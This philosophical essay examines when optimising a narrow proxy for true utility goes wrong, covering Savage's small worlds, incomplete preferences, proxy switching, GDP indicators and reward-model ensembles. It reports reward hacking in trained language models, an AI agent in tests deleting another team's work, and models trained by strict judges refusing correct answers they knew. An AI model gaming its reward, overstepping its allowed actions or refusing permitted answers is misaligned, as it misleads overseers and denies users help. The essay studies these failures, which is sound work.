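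José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that utility can't be used both to guide decisions and to judge them, whether it summarises preferences or measures goodness. As Buchak (2009) explains in a review of the book, if utility summarises preferences, and choices reveal preferences, the theory can require people to be consistent but can't restrict what they choose in a new situation, because a new choice just reveals a new preference. If utility measures goodness, the theory can be used to judge new choices, but people can't use it to deliberate, because they have access only to their beliefs about what is good.

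The objection to the summary view is partly right. The traveller had never compared an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam with a 40% chance of Cardiff, yet her earlier preferences determined which one she should prefer. But if she chose the even chance anyway, the axioms would only require her to change some preference, which could be the one about Bangkok. They would give her even less guidance about a city she had never considered.

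The objection to the goodness view seems weaker. The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella has only beliefs about the weather, and she uses probabilities to decide. People who are unsure what is good can deliberate the same way if they have some idea of the possible answers and how likely each one is.

Bermúdez goes further and concludes that a theory that can't guide decisions can't be a standard for judging them, since its authority comes from its role in deliberation. Buchak disagrees. She points out that we judge people partly on things they can't deliberate about, such as how they framed the problem, so she thinks a theory can assess choices without guiding them. Alternatively, she suggests, we could judge people only on what they do with the facts available to them.

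### Standards and procedures

Consequentialists, who think that whether an action is right depends on how good its consequences are, have long used a similar distinction between an account of what makes actions right and a procedure for making decisions. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes the theory as "first and foremost a standard of rightness", which doesn't imply that people should spend all their time calculating which action is best. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) argued that practical objections to the theory fail because they confuse the two.

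Neth argues that consequentialist decision procedures are "often self-defeating in the long run" because they maximise a function that is a proxy. His examples are effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis, which puts a monetary value on a policy's gains and losses and adds them up.

Others had called consequentialism self-defeating for different reasons. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) considered whether living by it estranges people from their feelings and from one another, and whether that makes the theory self-defeating.

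Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, describes the usual defence of consequentialism, which is that it implies people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, and so should not calculate if calculating makes things worse. Neth can accept this defence because it preserves consequentialism as a standard by giving up the procedures he criticises.

It also leaves consequentialists with the problem of choosing a procedure. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that they should recommend one dominated by rules, but that this can be awkward for those who think rules play no part in making an act right. They might tell someone to follow a rule against breaking promises, then have to say that keeping a particular promise was wrong. Consequentialists need some way of judging outcomes to compare procedures, but ranking a few procedures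 by their results requires much less than writing down a utility function that covers every possible outcome.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis already make this kind of comparison. Adler and Posner (1999), in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, treat overall well-being as the moral criterion and cost-benefit analysis as a procedure for serving it. They argue that, with suitable constraints, it is better than other ways of evaluating projects. They call it a reasonable way to maximise welfare when people's preferences are undistorted or when analysts can reconstruct undistorted ones. *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* calls it "a mere proxy for welfare, and an imperfect one to boot", but values it as a safeguard against decisions based on guesses or on the wishes of the most powerful people in the room.

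These defenders agree with Neth that the metric is a proxy, but they compare the result of maximising it with a different alternative. Neth compares that result with the starting state or the best feasible state, but a government agency may have neither option. If giving up the proxy would mean letting the most powerful people decide, and they would take the agency from (3, 3) to (1, 1), then maximising *x* and ending up at (4.25, 0) is better, even though it lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25.

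Neth's criticism is also weaker against an agency that uses cost-benefit analysis only to choose among three draft regulations than against one that redesigns its rules every year to raise their measured net benefit. He gives no evidence about how many effective altruists or government agencies keep maximising a fixed proxy.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the axiom people are least likely to satisfy. The decision with ten features at five levels has about 48 trillion pairs of outcomes, and nobody has thought about more than a tiny fraction of them. This matters less if a preference is only a disposition to choose, because people can have dispositions about things they have never considered. But many philosophers think of preferences as judgements, and on that view people lack preferences about the pairs they haven't considered.

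Some gaps in a person's preferences remain however long they think. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who has no preference between bowling and a picnic. The tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. If the person had liked the two options equally, they would now prefer bowling, but they may well still have no preference. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give bowling the same utility as both the cheaper picnic and the more expensive one, while giving the cheaper picnic more utility than the more expensive one.

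Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that, under a technical condition on the prizes, a *set* of utility functions can always represent preferences that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. The person likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares the functions to members of a committee. The economist Robert Aumann proposed that a person may choose any option unless every member ranks the same alternative above it.

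Suppose that, in the running example, the decision-maker isn't sure how to trade *x* against *y*. One committee member counts *x* double and the other counts *y* double:

| State | 2*x* + *y* | *x* + 2*y* |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 4) | 8 | 10 |
| (4.25, 0) | 8.5 | 4.25 |

Both members rank (4.25, 0) below (3, 3), so Aumann's rule rejects it. The decision-maker can therefore avoid the end point reached by maximising *x* without settling the exchange rate between *x* and *y*. Anyone who values a unit of *x* at less than about 2.4 units of *y* prefers (3, 3) to (4.25, 0).

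The rule doesn't choose among the other three states. A stricter rule, called E-admissibility, allows only options that at least one member of the set ranks first. It rejects (3, 3), although that state is a natural compromise. But adding a third function that weights *x* and *y* equally makes (3, 3) acceptable, because (3, 3), (4, 2) and (2, 4) all score 6 on that function and tie for first. The options the stricter rule allows can therefore depend on exactly which functions are in the set.

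A series of acceptable choices can also lead to a bad result. Suppose someone at (3, 3) swaps it for (4, 2), and later swaps that for (2.8, 2.8), which scores 8.4 on both members. Aumann's rule allows each swap because it raises the score on one member and lowers it on the other, but the final state scores lower than the first on both. Bales and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that people might avoid it by making plans and sticking to them, or by taking their past choices into account.

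Decisions under uncertainty cause further disagreement. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two envelopes contains a bowling ticket and which contains a picnic ticket, and the left envelope also contains ten cents. Every utility function in the set gives the left envelope a higher expected utility, so the committee rejects the right one. But however the coin lands, the person has no preference between the two envelopes' contents. Bales and colleagues defend a principle that permits an act if, in every state, its result is not worse than that of any alternative, so they would allow either envelope.

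Using a set of functions helps when people don't know how to weigh the features they have listed, but not when they have left features out. If none of the functions in the set depended on *y*, they would all rank (4.25, 0) first.

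## Restricting the decision to a small world

A utility function can leave out most of what matters and still rank two options correctly. If two dealers offer a university department the same microscope on otherwise the same terms, the department can choose by price alone. It doesn't need to know how much originality is worth, because its research will be just as original whichever dealer it picks. One could therefore reply to Neth that a narrow function is good enough if people first cut the problem down to one where nothing the function leaves out is at stake.

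### Savage's two proverbs

Savage (1972) introduces his theory in *Foundations of Statistics* with the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two states of the egg give six outcomes, the worst being no omelette and five wasted eggs.

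Even this list of acts may be too short, because a cook who ruins the omelette must then decide what to have for breakfast. Savage replaces the act of breaking the egg into the bowl with several plans, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", so that the cook makes a single choice of plan instead of a chain of decisions.

Savage sums up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to decide now on a policy for the rest of their life that covered every way the world might turn out. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. He says people can't even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

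The opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". For Savage, this means artificially confining attention to a *small world*, one small enough that a person can look before leaping there. The *grand world* contains everything that could matter to the person. Savage could give no criteria for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience, although people largely agree about it in practice. Within a small world, he wanted to use his theory to check his own decisions for consistency and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones.

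Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that economists now apply the theory everywhere. He compares them to people who use flat geometry on a globe, where the angles of a small triangle add up to almost exactly 180 degrees but those of a very large one can add up to far more. According to Binmore, Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. Savage actually used the phrase about planning a whole life, but his remarks about picnics and chess suggest that he would have agreed with the broader claim.

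On Binmore's reading, Savage restricted the theory because his axioms require judgements to be consistent but not accurate. A person can still use consistency to test their gut feelings. They imagine each thing they might learn, ask what they would then believe, and revise these judgements until they are consistent. Savage did something similar when he changed his answers to Allais's problem after learning that they were inconsistent. But a person can finish this process only if they can think of everything they might learn. If something happens that they never considered, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, they may have good reason to rethink their probabilities from scratch.

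*Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap. Meeting this condition isn't enough to make a narrow utility function safe, because a department could foresee everything that might follow from hiring each candidate and still score the results by counting papers.

### When a narrow function gives the right answer

A narrow function ranks two options correctly if they don't differ in the features it omits, or differ too little in them to change the ranking. In the running example, where true utility is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*, the proxy correctly ranks (3.5, 3) above (3, 3). It also correctly ranks (3.5, 3) above (3, 3.2), because the extra 0.5 of *x* outweighs the missing 0.2 of *y*. But it wrongly ranks (4, 2) above (3.5, 3), because the extra 0.5 of *x* is less than the 1 unit of *y* lost.

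The loss is limited, as with any proxy whose errors are small. If the unmentioned features add at most *d* more to one option's true utility than to another's, someone who picks the option with the highest score loses at most *d*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell impose the strict form of this condition on an AI system in one of their proposed remedies. The system may change the features in its proxy but must keep every other feature at its starting level. The proxy is true utility with those other features fixed at their starting levels, so the two are equal in every state the system can reach, and raising the proxy also raises true utility.

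With *y* held at 3, maximising *x* correctly leads to (3.58, 3), where the resources run out. True utility there is 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But the result depends on where *y* starts. From (1, 1), the same procedure leads to (4.17, 1), where true utility is only 5.17. From (4, 2), which already uses all the resources, it can't improve anything. Holding *y* fixed prevents a loss but doesn't ensure that the system finds the best state.

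The proposition holds even when features interact. For example, a department that wants more papers only if they are original can maximise its paper count while keeping originality fixed at a level where it wants more papers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the condition is hard to enforce, because the unmentioned features are presumably numerous and unknown.

### Knowing that the simplification is safe

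The department can see that both dealers are selling the same microscope. In less obvious cases, checking that the options don't differ in other ways seems to require examining everything the small world was supposed to let people ignore.

Savage ran into this problem in his example of a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each of these small-world outcomes seems definite but is a gamble in the grand world, because its value depends on what else happens. The convertible is worth more if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth more if someone in his family falls ill.

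Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if it obeys his axioms and has the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. A small world can obey the axioms without being a microcosm. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cold one are equally likely, and the convertible is worth 3 more to him than the cash if the summer is hot and 1 more if it is cold. A hot-summer ticket gives him the convertible if the summer is hot and the cash otherwise. A cold-summer ticket gives him the convertible if the summer is cold and the cash otherwise. The hot-summer ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 more to him than the cash, and the cold-summer ticket is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 more.

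An analyst who gave the convertible its average extra value of 2, whatever the weather, would value both tickets equally, at 1. If the analyst instead used that average to infer Jones's probabilities from his bets, they would conclude that he gives a hot summer a 75% chance, when he actually gives it 50%. Jones's preferences are consistent, but the small world misrepresents his beliefs.

Savage found a condition that rules this out. For any two small-world outcomes *f* and *g*, and any small-world event *B* with some chance of happening:

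E(*f* − *g* | *B*) = E(*f* − *g*)

In words, learning that *B* has happened doesn't change how much better *f* is than *g* on average. Jones's summer violates this condition, since the difference between the convertible and the cash is 3 in a hot summer and 2 on average. An ordinary lottery satisfies it, because the numbers drawn have no bearing on how much he would enjoy a car. But Savage saw no way to verify the condition without "taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be misled, but considered the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

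The philosopher James Joyce has tried to make decision theory work for small worlds. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, reports Joyce's objection that David Lewis's version of the theory doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. Drawing on Joyce's work, Allwein, Yang and Harrison (2011), in *Qualitative Decision Theory via Channel Theory*, define a grand-world problem as one where no further fact would make any outcome better or worse. They describe reaching such a problem by repeatedly adding detail to a small world.

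In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) credits Richard Jeffrey's theory with a neat solution. Jeffrey sets the value of each outcome to the average value of the more specific ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. If Jones splits hot summers into wet ones and dry ones, the average for hot summers stays the same, so he reaches the same decision with a coarse description as with a detailed one. Jeffrey's method also gives the two tickets the correct values, because it values the convertible together with the weather in which Jones gets it.

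This works only if the coarse value is the average over everything left out. A department that scores candidates by their expected number of papers ignores originality instead of averaging over it. Jeffrey's theory defines the value each candidate should have, but the department still has to work it out.

Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, accepts that considering more can change the answer. In one of his examples, someone is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car for a work trip. There is a 40% chance that the department will pay for the Alfa, which is worth 10 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The Alfa's expected utility is 3.4, compared with 2 for the economy car. But the head of department would disapprove of the Alfa, and counting this lowers the two values to 8 and −4. Its expected utility falls to 0.8, so the economy car is better.

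Loui compares the problem of relevance to knowing which stones to leave unturned without first turning them over. He proposes starting with a small model and enlarging it while there is time, treating each result as an argument that a fuller analysis could defeat. People can follow this advice, but it gives them no assurance that they stopped at the right point.

Checking for differences is still easier than evaluating the grand world. Anyone can see that *y* is 3 in both (3, 3) and (3.5, 3) without knowing how much *y* matters, and a rough limit on the differences is often enough. But a person must either have thought of *y* or have a general reason, as with the lottery, to believe the choice affects nothing else.

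### Things nobody has thought of

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when someone who is unaware of part of a problem will still make the choice she would make if she were fully aware. They give two conditions that are jointly sufficient. One is that her utility has the multiplicative form:

U = *u* + *v* + *kuv*

Here *u* is the utility of the consequences she has considered, *v* is the utility of the rest, and *k* is a constant for which 1 + *ku* and 1 + *kv* are always positive. The choices she is considering must not affect *v*. This is the same requirement as holding unmentioned features fixed, and it fails in the running example when raising *x* means giving up *y*.

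The other condition is that the events she has considered are statistically independent of those she hasn't. She needs this only if *k* isn't zero. With invented numbers, Grant and Quiggin's example of flood insurance for a house in Houston can illustrate the condition. A homeowner's utility for total wealth *c* is 1 − 2^(−*c*), which has the required form with *k* = −1. Her house is worth 2, there is a 10% chance that a flood will destroy it, and full insurance costs 0.5. She hasn't considered that she might also lose her job, which is worth another 2.

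| What the calculation includes | Expected utility without insurance | Expected utility with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The house only | 0.675 | 0.646 |
| The house, and a separate 10% risk to her job | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| The house, and a job she would lose in the same flood | 0.844 | 0.885 |

If the risks are separate, leaving out the job doesn't change the decision. If the same flood would cause both losses, she should buy the insurance, but declining it looks better in her small world. Her choice doesn't affect whether she loses her job, but she goes wrong by ignoring that she would lose it when she most needed the money.

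Grant and Quiggin extend the result to someone whose awareness grows over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, she can take new possibilities into account without revising her earlier plans. They call the conditions "quite stringent", and she can't check them directly, because they concern things she hasn't thought of. But past surprises may give her reason to believe her model is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin suggest that she could then supplement it with rules of thumb learned from experience, such as the precautionary principle.

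### A hip operation now or in ten years

In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, Rex Brown (2012) describes using decision theory to decide when to have his arthritic hip replaced. In 1989, when he was 55, he could have the operation immediately or wait about ten years. His first impulse was to have it immediately, but his surgeon advised him to wait.

Brown, a decision analyst, gives possible numbers for his reasoning. If he had the operation, there was a 40% chance that he would need another one. He assigns a utility of 50 to needing a second operation, 90 to needing only one, and 60 to waiting, which meant continued pain. The expected utility of operating was therefore 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, higher than that of waiting. On these numbers, waiting would be better only if the chance of a second operation were above 75%.

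The model treated waiting as a ten-year commitment, although Brown could have changed his mind at any time, perhaps because surgery had improved. He recognised that this made waiting look worse than it was. Adjusting for it strengthened the case for waiting, but not enough to change his decision. On the numbers above, the freedom to reconsider would have had to be worth more than 14 to change it.

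He also compared the options on each criterion using one, two or three pluses or minuses, which was easier than choosing exact numbers. He gave extra weight to the surgeon's advice to wait, because he thought surgeons tend to recommend too much surgery. Brown used the decision as a case study for a middle-school class, and most of the pupils voted for the operation. By then he had reached the same conclusion. The surgeon admitted underplaying some considerations and agreed to operate.

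Brown's decision is close to the best case for a small world. He had only two options, and he could name an important omission, work out which option it favoured and judge whether it was large enough to matter. But that last judgement was informal, and he had leaned towards the operation from the start.

Two months after the operation, Brown ignored advice to avoid jolting his hip and went to a high-impact aerobics class. This dislodged the new hip, and twenty years later he still had a painful limp. He blames wishful thinking about his own behaviour. In a separate calculation, he puts the chance of a second operation at 10% if he avoided jolts and 50% if he didn't. Even at 50%, operating would have scored 70, which is still higher than waiting. But the model didn't include a lasting limp as an outcome, so that comparison can't show whether he chose well.

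In an earlier case, by contrast, Brown's model left out a deciding factor. In 1961 he advised the European vice-president of Stanley Tools on where to put a regional headquarters. The model covered only the economic criteria the vice-president had specified, and it favoured southern Germany. The vice-president chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children.

### More options and new ones

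Brown could examine both of his options, but examining every option gets harder as the list grows. Suppose each option has an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw that also gives it a very high proxy score. With two options, there is about a 2% chance that at least one has such a flaw. With 100 options, the chance is about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Someone who picks the option with the highest score will pick a flawed one whenever there is one.

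The running example is worse, because the flaws aren't a matter of chance. If the only options are (3, 3) and (3.5, 3), maximising *x* picks the better one, worth 6.5. Adding (4, 2) changes the choice to that option, worth only 6, and then adding (4.2, 0.6) changes it to one worth 4.8. The proxy worked at first only because neither option had more *x* but less *y* than the other.

When *y* is 3, *x* can be at most 3.58, so any option that scores higher must have *y* below 3. A search for higher scores will therefore find exactly the options for which the small world is unsafe.

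The problem is harder still when the decision-maker can invent options during the search. Savage's cook knows all the acts before choosing one, but an engineer, a tax lawyer or an AI system may come up with something that nobody thought to check. Comparing two clean-up programs by the disk space they free is reasonable if both delete only temporary files, but not if an AI agent can also delete another team's work, as one did in Gray Swan's tests. The agent's designers could keep the small world safe by allowing only actions they had already checked, but they would then lose any better solution they hadn't thought of.

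## Changing the proxy or using several

Proxy failure comes from maximising one narrow function all the way, so changing the function in time might avoid it. For example, a department that has counted papers for five years can start grading originality instead. Neth thinks this reply is partly right, but that its precise version assumes too much.

### When to switch

A person who changes proxies needs to know which feature to pursue next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility rises per unit of resources moved into a feature:

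sensitivity of feature *i* = (∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

The numerator is how fast true utility rises with the feature, and the denominator is how fast the cost rises. In the running example, true utility is *x* + *y* and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. At (4, 2), the sensitivity of *x* is 0.09 and that of *y* is 0.36. Moving one of the 20 units from *x* to *y* lowers *x* by 0.09 and raises *y* by 0.32, so true utility rises from 6 to 6.23. Someone who has been maximising *x* should therefore switch to *y*. At the best state, (3.32, 3.32), both sensitivities are 0.14, and switching can't raise true utility any further.

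In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals. At each check, the person gives an AI system a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the system off.

Even the right proxy does not protect against a system that may destroy much of one feature for a tiny gain in another. The safest response is still to switch such a system off immediately, but then we gain nothing from it.

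An *efficient* system avoids this waste by lowering a feature only when it uses the freed resources to raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, an efficient system that raises it also raises true utility, as long as the system stays close to the current state. It moves resources from less sensitive features to more sensitive ones, which adds more true utility than it removes.

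The guarantee is only local because sensitivities change as resources move. At (4, 2), *x* uses 16 units and *y* uses 4. The result of switching to *y* depends on how many units the system moves before the next check:

| Units moved from *x* to *y* | State at the next check | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 |
| 6 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 12 | (2, 4) | 6 |
| 14 | (1, 4.17) | 5.17 |

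With 4 units per check, the person soon alternates between (3.58, 3) and (3, 3.58), both close to the best state. With 14 units, the person alternates between (1, 4.17) and (4, 2), and true utility at the checks never exceeds its starting value.

Improvement can also stall. Suppose there are three features, the proxy can include only one, and two are tied for most sensitive. Raising one of those two may just take resources from the other, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gain.

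Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's last method avoids this by pairing the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one and holding all the others fixed. The proxy is true utility with those other features at their current levels. With only two features, that would be true utility itself, so the example needs a third. Let true utility be *x* + *y* + *z*, with the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 28:

| State (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Next pair | True utility |
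|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2) | *z* and *x* | 9 |
| (3.32, 3, 3.32) | *y* and *x* | 9.64 |
| (3.17, 3.17, 3.32) | *x* and *z* | 9.66 |
| (3.25, 3.17, 3.25) | *y* and *x* | 9.67 |

The best state has each feature at 3.22. True utility never falls on the way there, which is true of any system that holds the unmentioned features fixed. The process can settle only where all the sensitivities are equal and all resources are used. Under the paper's assumptions, this is the best feasible state.

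| Method | Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off at once | No loss and no gain | A system that people can switch off |
| Put the most sensitive features in the proxy | True utility rises until the top sensitivities tie | An efficient system, slow enough for people to react, that lets them change the proxy; knowledge of which features are most sensitive |
| Pair the most and least sensitive features | True utility approaches its maximum | The requirements above, with every other feature fixed and knowledge of which feature is least sensitive |

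The paper also assumes Compactness, smooth functions and, roughly, diminishing returns, meaning that each further increase in a feature adds no more value and uses no fewer resources than the previous one.

### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Neth objects that people use proxies because they lack the measurements these methods require. Any feature might have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also measure true utility to find the sensitivities. The pairing method also requires people to hold features constant even though they may be unable to measure them, and it relies on Compactness, which excludes utility functions with a lower bound.

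The objection about Compactness seems the least serious. Replacing *x* + *y* with the bounded function that ranks states in the same order multiplies both sensitivities by the same factor. The method therefore leads to the same choices and the same state, even though Compactness fails.

The objection about measurement is stronger, but choosing a direction takes much less information than writing down a utility function. A department only has to judge whether another month of staff time would do more good spent improving a paper or starting a new one. If there are ten features with five levels each, a full list of outcomes has almost ten million entries, but finding the most sensitive feature takes only nine such comparisons. The department would have to repeat them as circumstances changed, but nine is manageable.

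These judgements also don't need to be very accurate. Overestimating the sensitivity of *x* by a factor of two has the same effect as doubling the weight of *x* in a tradeoff proxy, which does very little harm. Rough rankings are most reliable when sensitivities are far apart, and that is also when switching proxies helps most.

But a ranking can include only the features people have thought of. Suppose nobody has thought of *y* in the example with three features. However often people switch between *x* and *z*, an efficient system can keep taking resources from *y*. If it ends up maximising *x* + *z*, it reaches (3.75, 0, 3.75), where true utility is 7.51, down from 9 at the start.

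A rough ranking is also more useful to people than to machines. A department head who decides that originality now matters more can ask colleagues for original work and read what they write. An AI designer who decides the same thing still has to give the system some score for originality, which will be another proxy.

### Using several proxies at once

People can also use several proxies together. Suppose one proxy is *x*, another is *y*, and the decision-maker maximises the lower of the two. This leads to the best feasible state, (3.32, 3.32), whereas maximising either proxy alone gives a true utility of 4.25. The combination works because each proxy includes what the other leaves out.

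If every proxy leaves out *y*, any combination of their scores, such as the average or the lowest score, also leaves out *y*. The combination is therefore another subset proxy, and maximising it drives *y* to its minimum.

Averaging can even make this more certain. Suppose five proxies each equal *x* plus an independent random error. As measures of *x* + *y*, they also share an error of −*y*. Averaging the five reduces the random errors but does not change the shared one. The average is therefore a more accurate measure of *x*, and maximising it leads more reliably to (4.25, 0).

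### GDP and its supplements

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, is probably the most influential proxy in public policy. Yet the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* recounts that Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, had already told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from such a measure.

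Neth counts policies that aim only to raise GDP as proxy optimisation. How much harm they do depends partly on whether the things GDP leaves out compete with it for resources, and often they don't. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), written at the request of the UN Secretary-General, says that economic growth has helped governments pay for health systems and schools. But it also notes that healthy life expectancy in Northern America stagnated in the early 2010s and then declined, even before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP grew strongly. GDP was therefore a poor guide to healthy life expectancy there, though this doesn't establish that growth caused the decline.

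The Group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators to use alongside GDP. The indicators include healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness, trust in other people, income inequality and the condition of ecosystems. A government that watched them all would notice many harms that GDP does not reflect.

However, the indicators may share some of GDP's omissions, because the Group prioritized things that countries already measure regularly. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Group acknowledges that no comprehensive measure captures how one country's actions affect others, and that nobody can meaningfully reduce torture or forced disappearances to a metric. For such violations, it recommends qualitative monitoring and strong institutions in addition to numbers.

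Several of the indicators also lag by two to four years on average, while GDP comes out every quarter. Someone who changes proxies has to notice harm before it has gone too far, and a government using these indicators might learn of it only after an election.

A dashboard also doesn't specify how to trade one indicator against another. If it reported *x* and *y* without weights, it couldn't rank (3, 3) above (4.25, 0), because *x* is higher in the second state. One advantage is that nobody can maximise 31 numbers without first deciding how to combine them. But a government choosing between two budgets needs some way to compare them.

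A single headline number would settle the comparison, but would probably be a tradeoff proxy. The Group considered adjusting household income for inequality, then lowering the result further where health or the environment fell short of a benchmark, but its members couldn't agree on a headline number. The Group describes equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index uses, as transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Weights based on people's preferences would be better justified, but for many features nobody has estimated them.

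Governments haven't agreed either. Of more than 160 submissions summarised in a September 2026 paper, some favoured no headline number, some favoured a few and others favoured a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

Some countries already use several measures and revise them. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures published every year and seven published every quarter. Officials changed the proxy to give more weight to inequality, including unpaid care work, only after the pandemic exposed gaps in the UK's indicators. They did this without writing down a broad utility function.

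### Ensembles of reward models

Developers who train a language model with a reward model instead of human raters can use several reward models, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that if one scores an output too highly, the others won't.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and used a much larger reward model to stand in for true utility. They had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one the ensemble scored highest. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, ranking answers by their average score eventually led to worse picks, but ranking them by each answer's lowest score from any of the five models, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, didn't. In reinforcement learning,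 these two cautious rules reduced the problem but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models work better when their members differ more. On a summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to compare the original model's summaries with those picked by a single reward model or an ensemble. The single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and to 90% for one whose members had separate initial training.

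Yet the reward models in an ensemble all rewarded some of the same flaws. After training for helpfulness, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy led a model to leave out numbers, which kept it from getting them wrong. None of the reward models in that ensemble rewarded specific answers enough, so combining them didn't help.

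Using models from different developers doesn't solve this either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four evaluators from different model families scored answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an extra judge is worth. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

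*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, the correlation between judges was about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Ensembles still helped when the researchers picked among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Five judges together chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average.

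They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. The scores would be identical if the judges were right and long answers really were one point better. Disagreement among judges doesn't help, because it reflects only the errors they don't share. Detecting a shared error requires outside information, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, or additional assumptions.

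In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, for example, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other models as judges. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training data, one trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Two models trained with a majority vote of five judges still refused 85% and 95%, because the judges shared a tendency to reject these answers. Strictness alone explains only part of this. When random rejections made the models abstain as often as a strict judge did, they refused to name 19% and 50% of these capitals. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the problem.

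*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble of measures grows, training on it approaches the best policy if the measures have no shared bias. If they do share a bias, training approaches the policy that scores best on their biased average. Adding one measure that includes a missing feature can therefore help more than adding any number of measures that leave it out.

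### Replacing a beaten benchmark

When an AI system beats a benchmark for intelligence, such as playing chess, sceptics who reply that this isn't what they meant by intelligence are often accused of moving the goalposts. Neth argues that their reply is often reasonable, because a benchmark is a proxy for intelligence. If a system can pass the benchmark without being generally intelligent, people have learned how the proxy is imperfect and should update it. He takes the same view of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

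Replacing a benchmark that a system has passed is justified only if there is other evidence that the system lacks the wider ability the benchmark was meant to measure. A chess program's inability to do anything else is such evidence. But someone who rejects every benchmark as soon as a system passes it isn't correcting a proxy, because no result could change their mind.

Success on many benchmarks is also better evidence than success on one, if they test different things. A sceptic can still argue that the benchmarks all leave out the same ability. This argument is much more convincing if the sceptic names the ability and proposes a test for it before a system passes the existing benchmarks.

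## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

A proxy that fails when someone maximises it may do no harm when someone only raises it a little. For example, a department could try to publish ten more papers this year instead of as many as possible. Neth allows that proxies might be okay for people who "don't optimize too hard". This reply to his dilemma is less demanding than the others because nobody has to write down a better function, but people still have to know how much optimisation is too much.

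### Stopping early

In the running example, where true utility is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*, someone who starts at (3, 3) and spends the spare units first will be better off than at the start if they stop anywhere before *x* reaches 4. The best place to stop is (3.58, 3), where the spare units run out.

This depends on the route. On the straight line to (4.25, 0), true utility falls from the first step, so no stopping point is better than staying put.

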